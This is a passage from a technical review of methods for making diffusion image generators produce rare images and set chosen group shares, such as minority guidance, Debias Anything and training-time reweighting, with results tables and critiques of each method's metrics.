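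The extra noise would ruin the picture if it lasted until the end, so the method needs a sampler that adds fresh random noise. This gradually replaces the old noise with new noise of the correct strength, and the excess shrinks at every step. Without fresh noise, the excess would remain in the finished image. However, the steps that remove the excess can also remove whatever was unusual about the starting point, so the method has to balance the two effects.

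Um and colleagues tested each part of their method on a toy dataset of two concentric rings, one dense and one sparse. Boosting without skipping roughly reproduced the original proportions. Boosting and skipping without fresh noise scattered points off the rings, as did temperature sampling, which here means dividing the score by a number above 1 at every step. Only the full method put extra points on the sparse ring without scattering points off the rings. The paper shows these results as plots and gives no counts.

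On CelebA, Boost-and-Skip cut the distance to the rarest real faces from 75.4 to 19.8. Further tests, in which ordinary sampling scored 85.0, show how easily the boost can go too far:

| Variance of the starting noise, with skipping | Distance to rare faces | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.4 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 51.5 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 23.6 | 0.77 |
| 9 | 219.2 | 0.05 |

Precision is roughly the share of generated images that fall within the range of the real ones, so nearly all of the faces generated at a variance of 9 fell outside that range. Boosting alone never brought the distance below 81.8. Skipping 20 steps without boosting reduced it to 55.2, but the faces were less varied than with ordinary sampling.

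The method's great advantage is its speed and low memory use. On small ImageNet images it took 0.98 seconds per image, the same as ordinary sampling, while self-guidance took 2.80 seconds and more than four times the memory. Its distance to rare images was 12.7, only slightly worse than self-guidance's 11.2 and better than ordinary sampling's 18.4.

However, boosting makes outputs far from the average more common, and these aren't always the rare ones. In the dataset of +1s and −1s, a sampler with no fresh noise turns starting values below about −1.28 into −1s, and doubling the spread of the starting noise raises the share of −1s from 10% to 26%. If the data were instead 45% −1s, 10% 0s and 45% +1s, the 0s would come from the middle tenth of the starting values, and doubling the spread would halve their share to 5%. Fresh noise would weaken both effects without reversing them. If a model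 arranged faces by age and its dataset were mostly children and pensioners, boosting could make middle-aged people even rarer.

### What the rarity scores measure

Researchers use three main measures to check that a sampler has reached unusual images. All three use the features that an image-recognition network extracts:

- Average k-nearest-neighbour distance (AvgkNN) is an image's average distance from the few real images closest to it. Sehwag and colleagues used five.
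- Local outlier factor compares how sparse an image's surroundings are with how sparse its neighbours' surroundings are.
- Rarity Score draws a neighbourhood around each real image, finds the smallest one that contains the generated image, and reports its radius.

The main results for CelebA rely on the first of these. The researchers chose the real photographs with the highest AvgkNN and measured each sampler's cFID from that set. A face could be in the set because of a hat, a tilted head, stage lighting or a bad crop. A lower cFID means that the generated images, taken together, look more like this mixture. It doesn't show whether any group's share rose, and the share of women could even fall if the unusual photographs happen to include more men.

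A comparison in *Boost-and-Skip* shows that this measure is very different from a count of minority features. One sampler was given CelebA's labels for minority features, such as eyeglasses, and steered directly towards them. Its distance from the rare faces was 52.0, compared with 27.3 for minority guidance, which doesn't use those labels (lower is better). Someone who wanted more faces with glasses might well prefer the first sampler, despite its much worse score.

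The quality scores also need careful interpretation. Ordinary sampling on CelebA had a precision of 0.97 when the reference set consisted of the rarest faces, although few of the generated faces can be that unusual. This is probably because rare photographs are far apart in the feature space, so the neighbourhood around each one is large enough to include ordinary faces. Boost-and-Skip had a lower precision of 0.77 but a higher recall, at 0.51 compared with 0.23 for ordinary sampling, so it covered more of the variety among rare faces but produced more failed pictures.

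### Rarity according to an outside encoder

Park and Um object that most earlier samplers treat an image as rare if the generator assigns it a low probability, because that low probability may reflect only the peculiarities of one training set. A dog on a white background could count as rare for this reason. They instead use an outside encoder, DINOv2, which learned from 142 million varied images. DINOv2 belongs to a family called joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which learn by predicting an image's features instead of its pixels.

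Their sampler, JEPA guidance, uses a quantity called the JEPA-SCORE:

JEPA-SCORE(x) = log σ₁ + log σ₂ + …

The σ values describe how strongly small changes to the image x alter the encoder's output. Earlier research found that their sum tends to be higher where the encoder's training images were densely packed, so a low sum indicates an atypical image. At intervals during generation, the program estimates the clean image, calculates roughly the ten largest σ values, and nudges the image to lower their sum. For text prompts, it doesn't nudge the image during about the first fifth of the steps, because the early estimates are too blurry for the encoder.

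Park and Um then used the JEPA-SCORE to judge the earlier samplers. In the table below, the first column of distances comes from *Boost-and-Skip* and the paper on self-guidance, and the other two columns come from Park and Um.

| Sampler, on CelebA | Distance to faces rarest by AvgkNN | Distance to faces rarest by JEPA-SCORE | Average JEPA-SCORE (lower is more atypical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 75.4 | 12.1 | −222 |
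| Sehwag and colleagues, adapted for unlabelled images | 28.3 | 61.6 | −139 |
| Minority guidance | 27.3 | 58.3 | −146 |
| Self-guidance | 18.6 | 61.8 | −172 |
| Boost-and-Skip | 19.8 | 67.1 | −203 |
| JEPA guidance | not reported | 8.5 | −301 |

As measured by the encoder, all four earlier samplers produced faces that were less atypical than those from ordinary sampling. Their faces were also much closer to one set of rare faces than ordinary samples were, and much further from the other set.

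On ImageNet, three of the four samplers produced somewhat more atypical images than ordinary sampling, scoring between −115 and −126 compared with an average of −102. The sampler from Sehwag and colleagues produced less atypical images, with an average of −72. But ordinary sampling came closer than any of the four to the real images that the encoder ranked as most atypical.

JEPA guidance lowers the same score that Park and Um use to judge it, so its result of −301 is unsurprising. This objection doesn't apply when comparing the earlier samplers with ordinary sampling. But the earlier samplers' failure may be specific to some kinds of image. They did make images more atypical with text prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where the average score was −292 for ordinary sampling, −311 for self-guidance, −322 for MinorityPrompt and −355 for JEPA guidance.

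The encoder's choice of rare faces may not be better either. Ordinary samples had a cFID of only 12.1 from them, which suggests that most of them have fairly typical features in the network that cFID uses. The two measures pick out very different photographs, and neither was designed to find socially disadvantaged people. The ostriches and stealth aircraft the encoder picked in CIFAR-10 may be a more sensible choice than a dog on a white background, but they are no more relevant to fairness.

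### Training the preference into the weights

The minority score can also guide training. Kim, Wi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Improving Diffusion Classifiers with Minority Preference Optimization* that the earlier samplers leave the model's internal representation unchanged. Their method, MiPO, changes the weights, so it is a training correction.

In MiPO training, the model generates a group of images for each prompt from the same starting noise, with different noise added during generation. Each image gets a minority score, and training makes the choices that led to above-average scores more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Training adjusts only a small set of added weights and uses captions but no new photographs, so MiPO has no new source of information about a group that the original model never learned to draw.

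With 1,000 captions on Stable Diffusion 1.5, MiPO raised the average minority score from 0.213 to 0.229, almost matching MinorityPrompt's 0.231. MiPO took one second per image, compared with 63 seconds for MinorityPrompt, because it does the extra computation during training. A score that predicts which pictures people will prefer fell from 5.8 with ordinary sampling to 4.4 with MiPO and 1.5 with MinorityPrompt.

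A text-to-image model can also act as a classifier. The program adds noise to a photograph, runs the network once with each possible label, and chooses the label that gives the most accurate estimate of the noise. Kim and colleagues tested this on 1,000 unusual CIFAR-10 pictures, which were far from their neighbours, and 1,000 typical ones, which were close to theirs. MiPO raised accuracy from 73.1% to 81.7% on the unusual pictures and from 79.2% to 82.5% on the typical ones.

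The test uses the model's weights directly and generates no images, so a sampler correction could not have produced this gain. The gain suggests that rewarding unusual outputs can improve how a model represents unusual things, if the reward changes the weights. But the same model's accuracy fell from 62.9% to 55.3% on LabelMe and from 81.8% to 76.8% on VOC2007, two collections with many cluttered scenes. CIFAR-10 contains animals and vehicles, so the result is only indirect evidence about groups of people.

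### Copies of training photographs

A sampler that seeks out rare images might find them by reproducing training photographs. This would not widen the model's range, and with faces it could expose real people, mainly those whose photographs were unusual.

Sehwag and colleagues checked whether their sampler produced copies of training images. They generated 50,000 ImageNet pictures with it and found the closest of the 1.2 million training images to each one. The average distance was 0.42, compared with 0.29 for real photographs that the model hadn't trained on. They then inspected the 500 closest pairs by eye and found shared shapes and textures, but no copies.

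The inspection of the 500 closest pairs is stronger evidence against copying than the average distance. Rare images are far from everything, so the average would be large even if some of them were copies. If 5% of the generated pictures were exact copies, with a distance of zero, and the rest averaged 0.44, the overall average would still be 0.42. But there would then be 2,500 copies, and they should have filled the 500 closest pairs. Sehwag and colleagues accept that a model trained on a less carefully chosen collection might memorise some pictures, which their sampler could then reproduce.

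Later work gives more reason to worry about sparse regions. Merger and Goldt (2026) argue in *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* that the same model can copy training images in some regions and produce new images in others. In their theory, a model copies where the expected number of training images in a neighbourhood is below one. Suppose a neighbourhood contains one in every 100,000 images of the kind the model is learning. A training set of 10 million images would have about 100 there, but a set of 10,000 would have 0.1 on average, so any example that did appear would have no neighbours for the model to blend it with.

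They tested the idea on models trained on small subsets of CIFAR-10 and CelebA. A generated picture counted as a copy if its distance to the closest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second closest. Copying was more common around isolated training images, and it became rarer as the training sets grew. The models memorised portraits with hats more than portraits without hats, which were less varied.

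Merger and Goldt used ordinary sampling, so they didn't measure whether a rarity-seeking sampler copies more. Their results imply that such a sampler steers towards the regions where copying is most likely, at least when the training set is small. But self-guidance may also steer away from memorised photographs, because the network can probably reconstruct them well, which would give them a low minority score. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers would need to compare each sampler's copying rate on faces with that of ordinary sampling, using the same trained model.

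### Running the samplers in reverse

The settings that make unusual images more common can also make them rarer. A user could do this by choosing the band of most typical images in minority guidance, a negative strength in self-guidance, or starting noise with a variance below 1 in Boost-and-Skip. The researchers warn about this in each case, as Park and Um do for JEPA guidance, and describe it mainly as a risk of deliberate misuse.

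A developer could also remove unusual people from the output by accident. Um and colleagues report that weaker starting noise in Boost-and-Skip can improve image quality, so a developer might weaken it only to get better-looking pictures. The quality scores would improve, and the loss would show up only if someone counted who appeared in the images.

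## Experiments with samplers that set the share of a named group

Several samplers take an attribute, such as gender, and a target share, such as 50%, and steer the output towards that share. A developer could use one to increase the share of women among the doctors a model generates. This approach avoids the main problem with rarity scores, which is that a cluttered background can raise them, but someone has to list the groups and choose the target shares.

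### Steering one image or a whole batch

Before generating each image, *Fair Diffusion* chooses at random whether to add guidance towards "female person" and away from "male person", or the reverse. Equal odds aim for 50% women, and other odds give other shares. The paper tests this method on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 150 occupations. The median share of women was within 4 percentage points of 50%, both for occupations that had leaned male and for those that had leaned female. Some individual occupations remained further from 50%. "Dishwasher" was difficult, probably because most training pictures that match the word show the appliance. Instructions to draw non-binary people gave unreliable results.

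Coin flips leave the count to chance, so in a set of four pictures, all four will show the same gender one time in eight. A preset gender can also conflict with what the model has already generated, as Parihar, Bhat and colleagues (2024) showed in *Balancing Act*. They sorted generated women's faces by how clearly a classifier read them as female, then steered them all towards male. The borderline faces changed cleanly, but the clearly female ones came out distorted.

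An alternative, distribution guidance, generates about 100 images together. At each step, a small classifier computes group probabilities from the network's internal activations, and these are summed over the batch to estimate each group's share. The program then adjusts the batch slightly to move the estimate towards the target. No face is assigned a gender in advance, so the borderline faces change most. The method needs a batch, and balance and image quality were both worse with batches of two. Choosing the gender by coin flip is still simpler for a user who wants a single picture.

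The usual measure of success is the fairness discrepancy. For an attribute with two values and an even target, it is

discrepancy = √2·|p − ½|

where p is the share of either group. An even split scores 0, and a set that shows only one group scores 0.71.

On a model trained on CelebA-HQ, a high-resolution selection of 30,000 CelebA photographs, Parihar and colleagues reported that guidance cut the discrepancy for eyeglasses from 0.251 to 0.014. d'Audiffret, Vladimirova and Franceschi (2026) reran the method for *Debias Anything*, which introduces a rival sampler, and got 0.666 before guidance and 0.187 after. Their starting figure is more believable because it corresponds to about 3% of generated faces wearing glasses, close to the 4.9% in the real photographs, whereas 0.251 would correspond to 32%. By the rerun's figures, guidance raised the share with glasses to about 37%, a large change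 but well short of half.

Adding up probabilities also means that a batch of only ambiguous faces counts as perfectly balanced if the classifier gives each face a 50% chance of being male. The paper's sample pictures show recognisable men and women, so this probably wasn't the main effect in its results.

The evidence is weaker for attributes with more than two values. Parihar and colleagues write that the method works for three age groups and four races, but their supporting table exactly repeats figures that another table gives for different methods and pairs of attributes. In results that d'Audiffret and colleagues reproduce, other researchers tried distribution guidance on Stable Diffusion with four racial groups, and the discrepancy fell only slightly, from 0.558 to 0.544.

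In *Fair Sampling in Diffusion Models through Switching Mechanism*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2024) describe a sampler that starts an image under one group's label, such as "man", and switches to another, such as "woman", partway through. The image keeps the first group's coarse features and gains the second group's details. They choose the switching point so that the difference between the two labels' effects has the same total before and after the switch.

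Switching is meant to make pictures with different labels look alike. Choi and colleagues trained a classifier on generated faces labelled Black or White and tested it on real ones. The classifier was wrong 8.5% of the time when the training faces came from ordinary sampling and 54.8% of the time when they came from switching, which is no better than guessing. Switching can produce bald women and men in pink dresses, so it loosens stereotypes, but it doesn't set the share of any group. And if a classifier can learn nothing about race from the faces labelled Black, a viewer may not see Black people in them either. Switching therefore doesn't resolve the objection that a group is missing from the pictures.

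### Debias Anything

Distribution guidance needs labelled pictures for every attribute it controls. d'Audiffret and colleagues replace the labels with sentences. Their sampler uses SigLIP 2, an image-text encoder that turns pictures and sentences into lists of numbers called embeddings. A picture's embedding is close to that of a sentence that describes it. To control the share of people with glasses, the user writes "a photo of a person with eyeglasses" and "a photo of a person without eyeglasses". Subtracting one sentence's embedding from the other gives a direction, and a picture's position along that direction is its score for glasses.

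The encoder works on finished pictures, but the sampler has to steer while the image is still noisy. Earlier methods gave the encoder the model's current estimate of the clean image, which is a blurred average early in generation. d'Audiffret and colleagues instead train an adapter, a small network that takes the generator's inner activations and predicts the embedding of the finished picture. The generator's weights stay fixed. One adapter serves every attribute. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, generating the training pictures and training the adapter took about 17 hours on one processor.

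The fairness term works on a batch. If 30% of 100 images should show some value of the attribute, the program reserves 30 places for it. At every step it assigns images to places so as to make this sum as large as possible:

f_fair = S(1, π(1)) + S(2, π(2)) + … + S(B, π(B))

Here B is the number of images, π(i) is the value assigned to image i, and S(i, k) is that image's score for value k. The program then pushes each image towards its assigned value. Suppose eight of ten faces lean female, two lean male, and the target is an even split. The program assigns the two male-leaning faces and the three most borderline female-leaning faces to "man", and the remaining five to "woman". Because each face is pushed towards one specific value, a batch of ambiguous faces would not satisfy the term.

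Strong guidance also makes pictures more alike. In the paper's examples, the fairness term alone turned every face to the front and centred it. A diversity term counteracts this with a version of Um and Ye's self-guidance that compares embeddings instead of pixels, so that changes in meaning count for more than changes in background or lighting. The two terms enter the sampler together:

modified estimate = D(x) + σ²·∇(w_fair·f_fair + w_div·f_div)

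D(x) is the network's estimate of the clean image, σ is the noise level, f_div is the diversity term, and the two w values set the strength of each push.

On CelebA-HQ, d'Audiffret and colleagues compared their sampler with distribution guidance and with Score Guidance, a recent method that uses example pictures of each group to steer generation. The table gives the distance from an even split in percentage points, calculated from the discrepancy, followed by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), where lower is better.

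| Sampler | Men and women | Black and White | Glasses and no glasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 18.2 points; FID 54.9 | 42.9 points; FID 62.8 | 47.1 points; FID 73.9 |
| Score Guidance | 0.1; 64.7 | 0.8; 65.4 | 5.3; 66.8 |
| Distribution guidance | 3.0; 50.1 | 12.9; 52.0 | 13.2; 50.5 |
| Debias Anything, gentler setting | 3.5; 48.7 | 10.4; 52.7 | 13.0; 45.2 |
| Debias Anything, stronger setting | 0.6; 50.0 | 0.6; 58.0 | 4.6; 59.8 |

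Guidance almost always lowers the FID compared with no guidance, but the real photographs used for comparison were balanced on the attribute, so a balanced set of pictures scores better even if each picture is no more realistic. Comparing the two settings of the same sampler is more informative. The last part of the correction, from 13 points to 4.6 on glasses, worsened the FID considerably, from 45.2 to 59.8.

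A further experiment on ordinary CelebA faces shows how much the adapter matters. It also used MIND, another measure of distance from real photographs. MIND projects the image features onto 1,000 random directions and measures how far the generated set would have to move along each to match the real set, so a lower score is better.

| Sampler | Faces with glasses | Discrepancy | MIND |
|---|---|---|---|
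| No guidance | 6.6% | 0.614 | 19.13 |
| Score from the blurred estimate, weight 200 | 9.5% | 0.573 | 20.51 |
| Score from the adapter, weight 200 | 27.4% | 0.320 | 8.92 |
| Score from the adapter, weight 600 | 39.0% | 0.156 | 15.12 |

At the same guidance strength, the discrepancy was 0.573 with the blurred estimate and 0.32 with the adapter, and MIND was 20.51 and 8.9 respectively. The paper's main text describes these differences as reductions made by the adapter, which means the first figure in each pair can be mistaken for the result before guidance. The figures before guidance were 0.614 and 19.13, so the adapter made a large difference and the blurred estimate hardly helped at all. For gender, which was nearly balanced to begin with, the two methods worked about equally well.

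Steering towards glasses also changed the mix of men and women. At weight 600, the gender split was 24 points from even, compared with 7 points before. The paper doesn't report which gender was in the majority. If women are 21% of people with glasses, as in *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization*, then adding more glasses-wearers with that gender mix would have lowered women's share of the faces from about 57% to 44%. That is only 6 points from even, so the guidance must also have changed gender directly.

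The diversity term helped more with gender than with glasses. For gender, it cut the discrepancy from 0.031 to 0.006 and improved every quality measure in the main comparison. For glasses, it made the pictures more varied and slightly better balanced, but the FID worsened from 11.5 to 12.4.

D'Audiffret and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the prompt "A face of a" followed by doctor, firefighter, nurse or receptionist, using 500 pictures of each. The average discrepancy fell from 0.564 to 0.200 for gender, from 0.752 to 0.206 for age and from 0.558 to 0.195 for race. A score of how well the pictures matched their prompts changed by less than 0.01. DiffLens, a method that uses labelled pictures to find and edit features inside the network, had much lower discrepancies for gender and age, at about 0.05, but a higher one for race, at 0.401.

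Guidance worked less well for some occupations than the average for gender suggests. By the paper's conversion, women were 51% of the doctors and 57% of the firefighters after guidance, but still 71% of the nurses and 77% of the receptionists. d'Audiffret and colleagues explain that the model almost never draws male nurses on its own, and that guidance can only reweight what a model draws. This can't be the whole explanation, because Seshadri and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion followed a caption's stated gender about 98% of the time. The model very probably learned how to draw male nurses, and would probably draw one if the prompt asked for one. But the adapter was trained on pictures made with prompts that never mentioned gender, so its training data included almost no male nurses.

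All these shares come from a classifier's counts. For gender and glasses on the CelebA sets, the team applied Teo and colleagues' correction for classifier errors, but only after generation. The paper acknowledges that the sampler could target the true share instead of the counted one only if the correction were applied during sampling. The age results show that the two shares can differ even when the classifier makes no mistakes. The sentence "a photo of a young person" tends to produce people in their twenties, but the classifier's youngest group ends at 19, so a sampler could follow its instructions perfectly and still score badly.

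### Finding rare attributes that nobody listed

People who list attributes in advance will miss some. RAIGen, the method of Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues, looks for rare attributes inside the model:

1. Generate 5,000 pictures from one prompt and record the network's inner activations.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder, a network that redescribes those activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once.
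3. Score each feature as d·(1 − ν), where ν is how often it is active and d is how far the pictures that activate it are from the average picture. Both are scaled to run from 0 to 1.
4. Show a language model the pictures that activate each high-scoring feature most strongly, and ask it what they have in common.

When the researchers ranked features only by how rarely they were active, 62.5% of the top-ranked features had no recognisable meaning, compared with 20% when they used the combined score.

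For "a photo of a doctor", the method found women, but also framed portraits and medical charts in the background. To check that such attributes were rare, 25 people each counted how many of ten random pictures per profession showed each attribute. On average, an attribute appeared in 0.7 of the ten pictures for chief executives and 2.6 for sheriffs.

Whether a rare attribute should appear more often is a separate judgement. For the prompt "a photo of an assistant", RAIGen identified cats and dogs, which appeared in 15% of the pictures. When Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues applied minority guidance to the same prompt, their share rose to 38%. A person reading RAIGen's list can see that more cats and dogs are useless for illustrating an article about office work, but a sampler that favours rare outputs produces more of them whether or not they are useful.

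The researchers also had a language model add the discovered attributes to the prompts. On prompts about professions, the deviation from an even split fell from 0.50 to 0.22 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and from 0.49 to 0.23 on its larger successor, SDXL. Scores for matching the original prompt fell slightly, from 20.3 to 19.8 and from 27.3 to 26.9. However, the researchers scored a mixture in which about half the pictures came from the original prompt and half from a prompt that named the attribute. Such a mixture is bound to be roughly balanced if the model follows its prompts. The result shows that the models could generate these attributes on request, but it is weak evidence for a particular remedy.

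RAIGen also can't find a group that the model never learned to draw, so people outside the model still have to identify those groups. When the team had a language model suggest under-represented groups instead, the groups it suggested for professions, such as non-binary cashiers and Hispanic teachers, appeared in about 2% of the pictures.

### Suppressing the majority

Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues tried reducing the share of the most common group in SDXL's pictures and letting the other groups make up the difference. They first generated 500 pictures each of doctors and managers, and an automatic annotator labelled 95.6% of the doctors and 87.0% of the managers as White. They then generated 500 more of each with a negative prompt, a list of things for the model to avoid, which included "caucasian" and "european".

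White people's share fell substantially, while Black people's share rose sharply and East Asian people's rose only a little. One would expect this if suppression simply removes pictures of White people. For example, if a model's doctors are 95% White, 4% Black and 1% East Asian, removing all the White doctors leaves a set that is 80% Black and 20% East Asian, because the remaining groups keep their proportions relative to each other. AlDahoul and colleagues' pictures from the same model show a similar pattern, with far more Black people than Asian people. A developer who wants a particular mix therefore has to set a target for every group.

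### Combinations of groups

Setting a separate target for each attribute doesn't control how the attributes combine. If a developer asks for half women, half Black people and half people over 60, a set of equal numbers of young White women and older Black men meets all three targets but contains no older Black women.

Parihar and colleagues gave their sampler separate even targets for gender and race, and the discrepancy fell from 0.256 to 0.075. A sampler can score well on separate targets and still produce the outcome just described. d'Audiffret and colleagues tried compound descriptions instead. When they guided generation towards "dark-skinned female with sunglasses", all eight faces in their example had the requested features. This shows that the combination is possible, but not that the sampler can give it a chosen share. In their runs, distribution guidance couldn't reach a similar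 compound target when it steered the batch as a whole.

The sampler could in principle reserve places for each combination. With two genders, three age groups and four races, there are 24 combinations, so a batch of 100 would have about four places for each. The rarest combinations would be the hardest for the model to generate and for a classifier to count.

Some evidence suggests that combinations of attributes, such as race and gender, have biases of their own. *Fair Diffusion* tested CLIP, the network that Stable Diffusion uses to read prompts, for a link between men and science and between women and the arts. The effect size was 0.63 for men and women in general, and 1.48 for White men and Black women. *Mitigate One, Skew Another?* (2025) introduces a measure of how correcting bias in one attribute changes the bias in another, and notes that research on intersecting biases in text-to-image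 models is still limited. No result here includes the share of a group like older Black women before and after a correction.

### Stereotypes and false pictures

Images can be evenly split between groups regardless of how each group looks. In the paper's examples, *Debias Anything* mainly changed the face and hair and left the white coats, helmets, poses and backgrounds in place. One advantage is that a woman who replaces a male doctor keeps his stethoscope and pose. But the new women could all be young and conventionally attractive without affecting the discrepancy.

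Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues provide the closest evidence on what stays skewed when shares improve. They compared 1,000 pictures of doctors from each of three versions of Stable Diffusion. Version 1.4 seldom produced female or Black doctors, and version 2.1 did somewhat better. SDXL overused some traits, such as beards, and put most doctors in the same kind of clinical office, while outdoor settings and vintage clothing nearly disappeared. Researchers who count only women and Black people can therefore miss a loss of variety in other traits. Because the study compared different models, it doesn't show that balancing one attribute narrows the others.

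A target share can also make a picture false. If a user asks for the signers of the American Declaration of Independence, who were all White men, a sampler with an even target for gender will show half of them as women. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured this loss of accuracy in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, using a test they built from 756 fact-checked cases. When their prompts for DALL-E 3 included instructions to show diverse people, the pictures contained more gender and racial groups, but the historical scenes were less accurate.

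Giving the model the relevant historical facts along with the instruction made the pictures significantly more accurate while preserving diversity. This remedy relies on the prompt, which can include facts about a particular event. A batch-level sampler has only its target share, so another part of the system would have to recognise prompts about historical events and turn the target off. *Fair Diffusion* applies guidance only to concepts in a lookup table, so a developer could do this by restricting the table to ordinary occupations.

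### The designers' replies

The designers mostly leave others to decide which share is fair. *FairGen* (2025), which presents another sampler of this kind, treats the definition of a fair distribution as outside its scope because the definition may depend on the use. d'Audiffret and colleagues write that their method can enforce a chosen distribution but does not show that the distribution is fair. They add that a mechanism that can set a group's share to one half can also set it to zero.

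*Fair Diffusion* argues that a user might reasonably choose to match current employment statistics, split the groups evenly, or temporarily over-represent a group to draw attention to discrimination. The paper concedes that its method doesn't produce an entirely fair model. It presents the method as a way for people to control an unfair one, and says that the data and the network may still need correcting as well.

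A research paper can reasonably leave the choice of target share to users, but a company that releases a sampler has to set a default. Most users will never change it, so in practice the company's engineers will choose the target share for them.

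## Comparisons with corrections made in the data or in training

Critics of sampler corrections often object that they leave the underlying bias in place. This could mean that the model's own shares are still wrong, so the skew returns as soon as someone stops correcting it. It could also mean that the model still draws the group badly, or that the network still links the group with a stereotype even when the finished pictures look balanced. These complaints suggest five tests of a correction:

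1. Does it work for prompts that its developers didn't use?
2. Does it work with a different sampler?
3. Does it last when someone trains the model further for another purpose?
4. Are pictures of the minority as realistic and varied as pictures of the majority?
5. Has the network's internal link between the group and the stereotype weakened?

A sampler correction fails the second test by definition. This is a serious weakness when anyone can download the model, but less serious when a company runs it on its own computers and controls every setting. A training correction could pass all five tests, but changing the weights doesn't guarantee that it will.

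### Reweighting the data

The simplest training correction is resampling, which shows the network rare examples more often. Qin, Zheng and colleagues tested this in *Class-Balancing Diffusion Models* on CIFAR-100-LT, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes whose sizes fall steadily from 500 pictures to five. They generated equal numbers of images for each class and compared them with a balanced set of real photographs using FID, where lower is better. Resampling raised the FID from 7.38 to 10.50. Giving every class equal time means repeating each picture in the smallest class 100 times as often as each picture in the largest, which probably encourages the network to copy the rare pictures.

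In 2020, Kristy Choi and colleagues proposed importance weighting, a subtler method, for GANs. It needs a small reference set with the desired mix of people, but nobody has to label anyone's gender or race. A classifier learns to tell the reference set from the large, biased one, and each training picture x receives the weight

weight(x) = d(x) / (1 − d(x))

where d(x) is the classifier's probability that x came from the reference set. Suppose that the biased set is 90% women and the reference set is evenly split. A perfect classifier that could see only gender would give each man a weight of 5 and each woman a weight of about 0.56. In 1,000 biased pictures, the 100 men and the 900 women would then count equally.

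Real classifiers can detect much more than gender, and they become overconfident. *Training Unbiased Diffusion Models from Biased Dataset* (Kim, Na and colleagues, 2024) applied the weighting method to diffusion models. In one test on faces, more than 75% of the biased set received weights below 0.01, so most of it had almost no effect on training, and the model overfitted the small reference set.

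Their own method, time-dependent reweighting, trains the classifier on noisy pictures as well. Noise makes the two sets harder to tell apart, so the weights become less extreme. But a weight that depends only on the noisy picture doesn't change the network's best estimate for that picture, only how much an error there counts. The method therefore also changes the target that the network learns:

new target = usual target + ∇ log weight(x_t)

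The added term is the difference between the scores of the unbiased and biased data. With a perfect classifier, the network would learn the unbiased score exactly.

One test of the new method used a long-tailed version of CIFAR-10, with 10,000 biased pictures and 500 reference pictures. Training on all the pictures without correction gave an FID of 12.99. The older importance weighting worsened this to 15.79, and the new method improved it to 11.51. Changing only the target achieved most of the gain, at 11.62, while using only the weights gave 13.27.

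A test on CelebA used four groups, with a target of 25% each and a balanced reference set of 8,140 photographs. A classifier counted the groups in the generated faces:

| Training method | Women, hair not black | Men, hair not black | Women, black hair | Men, black hair | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42.8% | 30.0% | 13.0% | 14.2% | 3.55 |
| Reference set only | 28.0% | 29.8% | 19.3% | 22.9% | 2.82 |
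| Importance weighting | 34.6% | 29.7% | 17.1% | 18.6% | 2.43 |
| Time-dependent reweighting | 31.0% | 27.8% | 20.1% | 21.1% | 2.40 |

Training on the reference set alone came slightly closer to an even split than time-dependent reweighting did. Reweighting also used the biased photographs, which improved image quality, as its lower FID shows. The method can therefore use a large biased collection without reproducing all of its bias, but it still requires collecting balanced photographs.

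Generated pictures were a poor substitute for real reference photographs. Kim and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to generate 500 pictures of men and 500 of women, so that gender was balanced. The FID, measured against a balanced set of real faces, was 95.6, compared with 21.9 for a model trained only on real reference photographs. Kim and colleagues attribute the poor result to biases in age and race that the prompts didn't control. Differences in framing and style between the generated pictures and the real photographs could also account for some of the gap.

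### Borrowing from common classes

Qin and colleagues developed their main method, class-balancing diffusion, from a correction to each sampling step. They derived a factor that would restore the right distribution, but found that a sampler couldn't feasibly compute it, so they built an approximation into training instead.

For each noisy picture, the network estimates the noise twice, once with the picture's true label y and once with a randomly chosen label y′. In simplified form, training minimises

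loss = (usual error) + τ·t·|estimate with y − estimate with y′|²

The second term pushes the model's estimates for different classes closer together. With τ = 0.001 and 1,000 noise levels, its weight rises from almost zero on clean images to 1 on the noisiest. The model can therefore learn the coarse structure of rare classes from common ones while preserving the details specific to rare classes.

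On CIFAR-100-LT, this lowered the FID from 7.38 to 6.26 and raised recall, a measure of variety, from 0.52 to 0.57. It also lowered the FID on the ordinary, balanced CIFAR-100 from 3.11 to 2.72, so some of the benefit is unrelated to imbalance. Developers can also apply the method to an existing model. Using it to further train a model already trained on CIFAR-100-LT lowered the FID to 5.85, a better result than using the method from the start.

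Borrowing features from better-represented classes makes sense for cabinets, which share corners and shadows with other furniture, but it is riskier for people. If a network trained on few images of a small ethnic group fills the gaps with features of the majority, the people it generates may look more realistic but be less recognisable as members of that group. An FID averaged over all classes could improve while this happened.

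The gains also depend on the data. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Diffusion Models for Class-Imbalanced Training Data via Capacity Manipulation*, reran class-balancing on a long-tailed version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes. For images 64 pixels wide, the FID worsened, rising from 8.84 to 11.71.

### Reserving part of the network

Hong and colleagues argue that common classes take up more of a network's capacity than they need. They trained a diffusion model on a long-tailed CIFAR-100 and then deleted the 10% of its weights closest to zero. The training errors for common and rare classes had been similar, but the deletion raised the error proportionally more for rare classes. This suggests that the model stored much of its information about rare classes in small, fragile weights.

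They also prove a result for two classes under simplifying assumptions. The share of the network's weight matrices whose updates mostly follow the majority is

Φ(c·(2a − 1)·√N)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a is the majority's share of the data and N is the number of pictures. The constant c is larger when the two classes pull the weights in more different directions. If a is 0.99 and c·√N is 1, the majority dominates 84% of the matrices. With four times as many pictures in the same proportions, it dominates 97.5%. So collecting more data without changing the mix could make the imbalance in capacity worse, although dominating the updates is only an indirect measure of capacity.

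Their remedy, Capacity Manipulation, splits each weight matrix into a general part and a much smaller reserved part. An extra training term compares the output of the whole network with the output of the general part alone:

extra loss = (ω_con − ω_div)·|whole − general|²

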